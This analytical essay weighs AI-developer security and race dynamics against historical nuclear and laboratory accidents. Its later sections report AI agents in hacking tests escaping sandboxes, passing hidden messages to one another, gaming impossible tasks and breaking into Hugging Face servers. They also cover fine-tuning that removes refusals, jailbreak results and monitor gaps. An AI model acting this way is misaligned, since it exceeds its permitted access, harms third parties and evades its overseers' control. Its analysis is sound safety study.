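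IFP argues that competition between AI companies weakens security. A company that spends heavily on security falls behind those that don't, and most of the damage from a stolen or sabotaged model would fall on others. The argument is convincing, but it is based on incentives rather than a comparison of companies under more and less competitive pressure. A close race also gives rivals more reason to steal models, which a sensible company would take into account.

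Construction is slow compared with AI development. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. Anthropic thinks AI could automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. If both dates are right, the most valuable models would exist for at least a year before anyone could protect them from the strongest states.

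Developers replace their models every few months, but they must agree on security features with chip designers years before the chips arrive. A building can serve many generations of models, so someone has to pay for it before knowing which models will need it. The think tank IFP estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars, a fraction of the hundreds of billions a year that companies plan to invest, mostly in AI data centres. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by the think tank IAPS, warns that these data centres are not on track to resist advanced states, and that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later.

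### Should governments lock down AI developers?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for tightening security at AI developers in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects superintelligence to give whoever controls it a decisive military advantage, and he thinks American companies protect their secrets so badly that China could easily steal them. He also argues that a secure lead would give the United States time to make its systems safe.

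The race models support the last point. But strict security uses up some of the lead, and the calculation above suggests that it may use up more than it saves when the lead is only a few months. Aschenbrenner's case is strongest if the leader is much further ahead than its released models suggest, or if AI is about to speed up its own development, which would make a few months decisive.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a different strategy in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), in which the great powers would keep dangerous AI from terrorists and other rogue actors, and deter one another from seeking dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that comes close. The first aim needs much less than SL5, because few terrorist groups could mount more than an SL3 attack. The second may even conflict with SL5, because a state can't deter a project it can neither see nor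 reach, and Thiergart wants SL5 largely to prevent sabotage. A rival that saw SL5 defenses being built might attack before they were finished. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count preventive war among the main dangers of a race to human-level AI.

Keeping dangerous AI from terrorists is harder than guarding the leading developers' model weights. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) models how falling costs steadily increase the number of actors who find a capability worth acquiring. When an open-weight model matches the leader's within months, perfectly protecting the leader's weights delays terrorists by only those months. To delay them longer, governments would also have to restrict what trailing developers publish, including those in other countries.

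Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that no country should race to human-level AI, even if it considers only its own interests. They doubt the winner could dominate everyone else and expect racing to make several kinds of catastrophe more likely. They set out the opposing view as a prisoner's dilemma. Each side gets a payoff of 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a side that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0.

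Theft changes this game. Suppose that when only one side races, the other steals the result with probability t, and both then get 2. Racing alone is now worth

4(1 − t) + 2t = 4 − 2t

which is less than 3 if t is above one-half. If theft is that likely, neither side gains by racing while the other holds back, so mutual restraint can last. But if one side expects the other to race, it still does better to race as well. The threshold of one-half depends on the payoffs, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum chose only to show the order of preference.

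A lead that a rival can easily steal is thus a poor reason to start a race. Good security can also make racing more attractive, because it lowers t. Aschenbrenner could reply that China is already racing, in which case security only protects the leader. Much therefore depends on what China is doing, and the public evidence on that is mixed. Governments could avoid some of the problem by agreeing on restraint first and then using security to keep other actors from breaking it.

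Supporters of openness would give up the lead. A developer that publishes its model has no weights to guard, doesn't have to vet its researchers for spies, and lets anyone examine its work. Small organisations get the same tools as large ones, and no single company or state gets a monopoly. The main objections are that publication is irreversible and that it helps amateurs, whom even modest security can stop. It also brings more competitors close to the frontier, which raises the risk in most of the race models.

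Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the choice between spreading and controlling general improvements in AI "highly contested" and take no side, but they suggest asking how long an idea will stay valuable and how soon someone else will find it. If rivals would discover a harmless efficiency trick within weeks, keeping it secret takes up research time and protects almost nothing. The case for secrecy is much stronger for a cheap method that lets an amateur make a public model give weapons advice, even if the secret lasts only a few months.

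## Accident records in nuclear, biological and AI programmes

How much a few months of secrecy is worth depends partly on how careful the next holders would be. The formula for laboratory accidents used so far gives every holder of a technology the same yearly chance of an accident, p. If the chances differ but the holders are still independent, the probability of at least one accident in t years is

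P = 1 − [(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)]^t

Suppose each of ten careful sites has a 0.2% chance of an accident in any year, about the rate estimated from American records of laboratory infections. The higher rates below are only illustrative.

| Who holds the technology | Chance of at least one accident in ten years |
|---|---|
| Ten careful sites (0.2% a year each) | 18% |
| Twenty careful sites | 33% |
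| Ten careful sites and one reckless newcomer (5%) | 51% |
| Ten careful sites and ten hasty newcomers (1% each) | 70% |

When each site's yearly chance of an accident is small, the overall risk depends almost entirely on the sum of those chances. One newcomer at 2% adds as much risk as ten careful sites at 0.2% each. With ten hasty newcomers, closing all the original sites would lower the overall risk only from 70% to 63%, whereas making the newcomers as careful as the original sites would lower it to 33%. The risk from proliferation therefore depends on how careful the newcomers are as well as how many there are.

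The formula also leaves out the severity of accidents, which varies enormously. A dropped brick killed one scientist at Los Alamos in 1945, while an influenza virus that probably came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial infected millions of people in 1977.

### Oak Ridge, Mayak and Windscale

The plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated uranium-235 for the Manhattan Project, and most of the staff did not know what it was for. The physicist Richard Feynman, who worked at Los Alamos during the war, described the consequences in a 1975 talk. Army officers knew roughly how much uranium-235 a bomb needed and assumed that smaller amounts were safe. But water slows neutrons, and slow neutrons split uranium-235 far more readily than fast ones. A small fraction of the amount needed for a bomb can therefore start a chain reaction when dissolved in water. The reaction could kill people nearby, though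 it would not destroy a city.

Feynman's colleague Emilio Segrè visited Oak Ridge and saw workers wheeling around tanks of uranium solution, and they planned to handle purified uranium the same way. Feynman then inspected the plant and found places where too much purified uranium would have built up. Oppenheimer had told him that if the Army refused to explain the danger to the staff, he should say Los Alamos could not take responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff knew how it worked. The officer in charge agreed after a few minutes. Once the engineers understood the problem, they redesigned the plant.

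Feynman liked a good story and told this one thirty years later, but the danger he described was real. In June 1958 enriched uranium solution ran into a drum at Oak Ridge and started a chain reaction that irradiated eight workers, all of whom survived. The staff knew about the danger by then, which made the plant safer but did not prevent the accident.

Wartime haste at most partly explains the two fatal chain reactions at Los Alamos, which happened after the race with Germany was over. Harry Daghlian dropped a brick onto a plutonium assembly on 21 August 1945, after Japan had announced its surrender. Louis Slotin was fatally irradiated nine months later, when his screwdriver slipped during an experiment with the same piece of plutonium. Both men had, however, learned their working habits during the war.

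The Mayak plant in the Urals made the plutonium for the first Soviet bomb. On 29 September 1957 an underground tank of radioactive waste exploded there after its cooling system failed and the waste dried out and heated up. The authorities moved about 10,000 people out of the area over the next two years without telling the villagers why. Zhores Medvedev, an exiled Soviet biologist, described the disaster in a British magazine in 1976, and a senior British nuclear official dismissed his account as rubbish. The Soviet government admitted the explosion in 1989.

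The Soviet Union built Mayak in a hurry and put plutonium production ahead of waste disposal, at first pouring the waste into a river that villagers drank from. But the explosion there came eight years after the first Soviet nuclear test, and the cooling system might have been neglected even without the pressure of a race. Racing is more closely linked to the reactor fire at Windscale, in north-west England, less than two weeks later. Britain wanted to test a hydrogen bomb before an international ban could stop it, and had altered the reactor's fuel to make more tritium for the bomb, which reduced the margin of safety. Harold Macmillan, the prime minister, withheld the full report on the fire because he feared it would harm his chances of nuclear cooperation with the United States.

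### Sverdlovsk and the influenza of 1977

The Soviet biological programme, which grew partly because officials believed or claimed that the Americans were cheating, had its worst known accident at Sverdlovsk in April 1979. Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues (2026), in *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, describe how someone at a military anthrax plant removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and did not replace it. The machines ran for several hours without it, and spores drifted over a ceramics factory and nearby homes. Workers had already complained about clogged filters, poor maintenance and spores in the air.

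Soviet reports give 96 cases and 66 deaths. Other estimates of the death toll are higher, at about 105 from witnesses, more than 100 in Manheim and Lewis (2022), *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, and as many as a thousand in one article. The KGB destroyed most of the hospital records, so 66 is best read as a minimum. Accounts of the date also differ. Soviet officials falsely dated the start of the outbreak to 30 March, and Dhawan and colleagues date the accident to 3 or 4 April. A team led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson later compared wind records with where the victims had been and concluded that the release took place on 2 April.

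The authorities blamed contaminated meat. They falsified medical records, killed more than a hundred stray dogs and other animals, and refused to let independent scientists investigate. Boris Yeltsin, the local party chief at the time, admitted the truth as Russian president in 1992. The government had a strong reason to lie, because admitting the accident would have revealed a programme banned by the treaty against biological weapons. Secrecy probably also made the accident more likely, because workers who complained about the filters could not go to an outside inspector.

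The influenza of 1977 is harder to explain. The H1N1 virus had disappeared from humans in 1957. It reappeared in north-east China in May 1977, spread through the Soviet Union that winter and then worldwide, mostly infecting people too young to have been exposed to it before. Many scientists suspect that human activity reintroduced it. *The Growing Phenomenon of ‘Frozen’ Virus Genome Sequences* reports that the virus's genes were almost identical to those of strains from 1950. Influenza changes constantly as it spreads, so the virus had probably been stored in a freezer for most of the intervening years.

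The old H1N1 influenza virus that reappeared in 1977 could have escaped from a laboratory or from a trial of a live vaccine, which contains weakened virus. In early 1976, an outbreak of a different H1N1 virus at Fort Dix, an American army base, had led the United States to prepare for an epidemic. *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment* recounts that experts at a World Health Organization meeting that April urged extreme caution with live vaccines against the Fort Dix virus, because they had heard that several researchers outside Western Europe planned to make them. The old virus returned a year later, and many samples of it grew poorly at higher temperatures, as weakened vaccine strains do, though others did not.

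Dhawan and colleagues go too far in treating an accidental release as settled. *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention* calls the escape theories unconfirmed. *The Modes of Evolutionary Emergence of Primal and Late Pandemic Influenza Virus* argues that the virus could have had a natural origin, partly because one of its genes resembled that of a 1947 strain and partly because the institution responsible would have admitted a release by now. Both arguments are weak. Viruses can mix their genes in a laboratory as well as in the wild, and the Soviet government maintained its false account of Sverdlovsk for thirteen years. A human source is by far the most likely explanation, but nobody has identified the laboratory or the trial.

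If a vaccine project caused the epidemic, the people responsible were hurrying to prevent an epidemic rather than to beat a rival state. The Cold War did affect the aftermath, since Western scientists avoided discussing a laboratory origin for fear of losing Chinese and Soviet cooperation.

### How often laboratories have accidents

In 2001 someone posted anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists, infecting 22 people and killing five. Manheim and Lewis point out that the attack was possible because a research laboratory had anthrax and had trained people to grow it. The FBI concluded that the culprit was a scientist at the army's own biodefence laboratory, who died before trial. The government nevertheless paid for much more research on dangerous pathogens. Congress's auditor counted 415 registered American laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment,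 in 2004. By 2008 there were 1,362, according to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*. The paper also counts 38 laboratories worldwide at the highest level.

More laboratories mean more chances of an accident, but the accident rate depends heavily on what researchers count and what they divide it by. The table combines the American figures that Klotz and Sylvester used, figures from *Containing the accidental laboratory escape*, and Canadian figures from *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2022* (Abalos, Gauthier and colleagues, 2023).

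| Record | Events | Divided by | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2004–2010, undetected or unreported infections | 4 | 2,044 laboratory-years | 0.2% per laboratory |
| United States, 2004–2010, all known infections | 11 | About 74,000 worker-years | 0.015% per worker |
| United States, 2004–2010, reports of a release | 639 | About 74,000 worker-years | 0.9% per worker |
| Canada, 2022, suspected infections | 2 | About 1,050 licences | 0.2% per licence |
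| Canada, 2022, confirmed exposures | 40 | About 1,050 licences | 3.8% per licence |

The worker-years are based on the assumption that the 2010 figure of 10,639 Americans with approved access was typical of the whole period. The number of Canadian licences is calculated from the published rate of 3.8 exposures per 100. Two of the rates match at 0.2% partly by coincidence, because a licence can cover several laboratories, many of them working with ordinary germs. *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) describes nine infections, six of which involved *Salmonella* or *E. coli*.

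All these rates are probably too low because some accidents go unreported. Workers fear blame, laboratories fear losing money, and governments fear embarrassment. Manheim and Lewis found 71 serious exposures or releases between 1975 and 2016, including some deliberate ones. A 2019 search of the medical literature had found only three of them. Most of the events on their list happened in the United States, where journalists and campaigners can request official records, so a more open country looks more accident-prone. If regulators hear of only one infection in three, the true rate at the ten careful sites would be 0.6%, and their risk over ten years would be 45% instead of 18%.

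Human error causes most laboratory accidents. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* cites a study of 309 incidents worldwide between 2000 and 2021, of which 69.3% involved mistakes in following procedures. Inexperience does not seem to be the only cause, since most of the infected people in the Canadian study had years of experience. However, experienced staff may do more of the dangerous work, and that study does not compare their infection rate with that of beginners.

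The SARS virus escaped from laboratories six times in 2003 and 2004, soon after scientists had begun to study it. A student in Singapore with too little safety training caught it from a contaminated sample of another virus. A researcher in Taiwan, hurrying to leave for a conference, cleaned up a leak badly and then flew abroad while infected. Staff in his laboratory worked shifts of 12 to 14 hours. In Beijing a student carried the virus home, and her mother died of it. These cases suggest that work on a new pathogen is riskier at first, but nobody knows how many laboratories had the virus, so we can't calculate an accident rate to compare with the rates for other pathogens.

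The Salk polio vaccine is a better example of unequal ability among holders of the same technology. In April 1955 American regulators, under political pressure, licensed the vaccine within a day and relied on the manufacturers to check that formaldehyde had killed the virus. Live virus remained in vaccine from Cutter Laboratories in California, which left 164 people severely paralysed and killed ten. Another manufacturer, Wyeth, caused 37 cases, and its report stayed confidential. The manufacturers had been given the same method deliberately, so this was not proliferation, but some used it less successfully than others. The rushed licensing also made it harder for regulators to find out which manufacturers had failed.

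Large accidents also happen without rivalry or secrecy. In 2007 foot-and-mouth virus leaked from a research and vaccine site in England through drains that managers already knew were damaged. In 2019 a vaccine factory in Lanzhou, China, used expired disinfectant and released bacteria that infected more than 10,000 people. None of the studies compares laboratories in a race with similar laboratories outside one, so they cannot show how much racing adds to the risk. There is much stronger evidence that secrecy makes the response to an accident worse, including Sverdlovsk and the two Beijing infections that an official report on the SARS escapes left out.

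### The break-ins by AI agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. To measure how good its models were at hacking, OpenAI had asked them to exploit flaws in software inside "sandboxes", which are virtual computers cut off from the outside. OpenAI's account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), describes how agents found a way to leave one another messages in a shared service for installing software. They also used that service to reach the internet.

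Many of the test tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Agents that were stuck looked for the answers elsewhere. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they found Hugging Face passwords that users had exposed online, combined them with previously unknown flaws, and ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. Most of the agents already had the answer they needed, but they had read online that the test also checked how an agent had found it, which OpenAI's version did not do.

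OpenAI missed several chances to stop the agents it was testing. One of its teams saw an agent using the agents' message board in late May. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, but the staff on duty let the test continue. In early July the agents overloaded the software service, and the security team rebuilt it and restarted the tests without understanding what the agents had been doing. By 8 July the agents had rebuilt their message board, and within a few days they were inside Hugging Face. KQED reports that Hugging Face detected the intruders and shut them out days before OpenAI traced the attack to its own tests.

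OpenAI already had a system that monitors its models' written reasoning but had not applied it to these tests. The company estimates that the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

Other leading developers have had similar failures. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models entered real outside systems during security tests. It had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. Meta and Google have also reported break-ins during tests. These companies are careful and have more money and expertise for containing a dangerous model than almost anyone who might copy one, but they do not yet have a low accident rate.

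Nobody outside the companies can calculate that rate. California sued OpenAI in November, and Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports an allegation that the company told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents, but made only 27 public. If that is right, the public knows of at most a third of the incidents. The number of tests that went as planned is also unknown.

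### Was it haste?

The best evidence that haste contributed comes from inside OpenAI. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint from The New York Times, reports that two employees warned executives months earlier about poor monitoring of the newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. According to the employees, the company added no security measures in response. Marcus's *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026) reproduces their account.

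David Robinson, who had led the writing of safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in the autumn. He complained that rushing from one launch to the next left too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI's trial-and-error method "guarantees periodic failures" and that these failures get bigger as the models become more capable.

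A company without rivals also has products to launch, so a deadline does not by itself show that a company is in a race. Joshua Saxe, an executive at the security company Abundant Security, directly links OpenAI's security to competition. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026) reports his opinion that it is what one would expect of a fast-growing laboratory more intent on beating its competitors than on strengthening its own systems.

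OpenAI blames training that sometimes rewarded models for cheating, safeguards it had left off its internal tests, and staff who were slow to pass on warnings. It does not mention haste, though a company facing lawsuits has good reason not to. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, quotes a spokesman who said the lawsuit singled out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

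The model mainly responsible for the break-in was also a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so a launch deadline cannot fully explain why it was badly monitored. All the companies with similar incidents are competing, so there is no unhurried developer to compare them with. Haste probably helps explain why OpenAI left its monitoring off and let the tests continue, but the same models might have escaped from a slower company that made the same technical mistakes.

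OpenAI slowed down despite competition once the damage was public. It suspended part of the training of its newest models, moved staff to security work, locked away the research model's weights and delayed a release. But the delay was short, and the company launched two major models in September.

### What a copy inherits

A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests and add safeguards around it, such as instructions, filters, monitoring and staff who close suspicious accounts. Someone who steals the weights gets the trained model without these other safeguards. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI tested its models with the software and instructions that ordinary ChatGPT users get, and their tendency to attack infrastructure during the hacking test fell by a factor of more than 100. A stolen model would run without similar instructions unless the thief chose to write them.

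A model's refusals are easy to remove once someone has the weights. In 2023 Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish showed this with Llama 2-Chat, an open-weight model that Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests. Using one graphics chip and less than $200, they trained the largest version until it refused only about 1% of such requests on two standard tests.

A distilled model may lose the original's safeguards without anyone intending it. A company that copies a model's answers wants useful ones, so it is likely to discard the refusals, leaving the new model none to learn from. The results for DeepSeek, which American agencies accuse of distillation, fit this explanation. In 2025 CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique and found that DeepSeek's safest model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. But DeepSeek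 may have spent less on safety training, so the comparison does not show that distillation caused the difference.

Copies can also inherit faults. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues made a model favour owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists also came to favour owls, although the lists never mentioned them. Harmful traits spread in the same way. The effect appeared only when both models had started from the same base model, so a company that distils a rival's product into its own model should mostly escape it. Someone who steals a model's weights or builds on an open-weight model also gets any hidden faults it has, so many holders' systems could fail together.

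A more durable safeguard is to leave dangerous material out of a model's training data. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed texts relevant to biological weapons before training models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models were no worse at unrelated tasks, and they still lacked much of the dangerous knowledge after the researchers trained them on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. But a filtered model can still use a dangerous document that someone gives it or that it finds through a search tool. These models were also small, and a much larger one might work out more of the missing knowledge.

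Removing material on hacking from training data seems to achieve less than removing material on dangerous biology. The Next Web reports that Moonshot left material on cyberattacks out of the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, which doubled its failures but still left it well above its predecessor's 33%. The skills that make a model good at programming also help it find and exploit flaws, so a developer cannot remove its hacking ability without making it worse at programming. Dangerous biology depends more on specific facts that ordinary users rarely need, which makes it a better candidate for filtering.

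Anyone with a model's weights can try to train it on the material filtered out of its training data, and people who already have that material don't need the model for it. Filtering therefore helps most against the amateurs who gain most from an open release. Even for them, knowledge may not be the main obstacle in biology, since beginners with AI models did no better at the main laboratory tasks in the 2025 trial than beginners without them.

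OpenAI expects other companies' models, including open ones, to soon become as capable as its escaped agents. Open-weight models were about six to eight months behind on hacking in late 2026, so open models as capable as those agents would be available online in early 2027. Some people who download them will run them without a sandbox or monitoring.

### Catching an escape

In 2005 a supplier of test kits mistakenly sent the H2N2 influenza virus to thousands of laboratories in 18 countries. The virus had not circulated since 1968, and young people had no immunity to it. Health authorities told the laboratories to destroy the samples, and Manheim and Lewis list no infections. The recall was possible because the supplier knew who had the kits and nobody had reason to keep them. OpenAI could similarly lock away its research model because nobody else had a copy. A developer that publishes its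 model's weights has no list of who has them, and many of those people would ignore a recall.

An escaped virus replicates in each person it infects, without anyone deliberately helping it. A large AI model needs many expensive chips, so it could not spread from one home computer to the next. The agents at Hugging Face ran code on other people's machines, but the model stayed at OpenAI, so OpenAI could end the attack by stopping the test. An agent that copied its weights to outside computers would be harder to stop, though its owner could still look for the unusual amounts of computing it used. However, people can copy models at will, and this is the more immediate way for a dangerous model to spread.

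AI accidents are also easier to reconstruct. Nearly fifty years later, nobody knows which freezer the 1977 influenza came from, whereas OpenAI could trace its agents' actions minute by minute and read their written reasoning. Three outside researchers spent six days at the company examining this evidence and described their work in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). But records are useful only if somebody reads them in time, and OpenAI didn't connect its agents with the Hugging Face attack until ten weeks after the first message on the agents' board. Someone who runs a stolen or downloaded model may keep no records, and would have little reason to share any they kept.

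Biology has better, though uneven, reporting rules. Canadian laboratories must report exposures to a national system. Under international rules, governments must report certain animal diseases within 24 hours and risk trade bans if they delay, but they have 48 hours to report human outbreaks and face no real penalty. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* describes the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026 that would require developers to report a short list of serious events. The bill covers only events outside "structured testing", and the Hugging Face attack began in a structured test. METR has also asked for independent investigators to examine the root causes of such incidents, including whether a company's training had rewarded the behaviour. The Decoder reports that this could take weeks or months.

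### When wider access makes accidents rarer

Accident records also contain the best arguments for sharing. At Oak Ridge, secrecy created a hazard, and explaining the danger to staff removed it. Hugging Face caught intruders that OpenAI had missed, and finished analysing the attack with an open-weight model. Experiments on published weights showed researchers how easily a model's refusals can be removed. Having more laboratories work on a virus can also produce a vaccine sooner, which matters if the next pandemic is natural.

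Whether sharing a technology makes accidents rarer overall depends on how much it improves safety at every site. If a technology spreads from ten careful sites, each with a 0.2% yearly risk of an accident, to twenty, and the extra scrutiny halves the risk at each site, the chance of an accident over ten years stays at 18%. If the ten new sites are hasty ones with a 1% yearly risk, the risk at every site would have to fall to a sixth of its original level to keep the overall chance at 18%. None of the accident records measures how much sharing improves safety.

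Developers can often share what others need for safety without sharing the dangerous technology. Staff at Oak Ridge needed to know how water affects neutrons, but not how the bomb was designed. Similarly, OpenAI could publish how its agents escaped, so that other companies could check their own sandboxes, without releasing the model. Some of that information also helps attackers, so a developer may have to fix the flaws before publishing.

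Outsiders who find a danger also need someone to act on it. Before the polio vaccine went on sale, the Swedish virologist Sven Gard was able to study Salk's method and presented evidence that it did not reliably kill the virus. Gard was right, but Salk did not make the changes that might have prevented the Cutter disaster.
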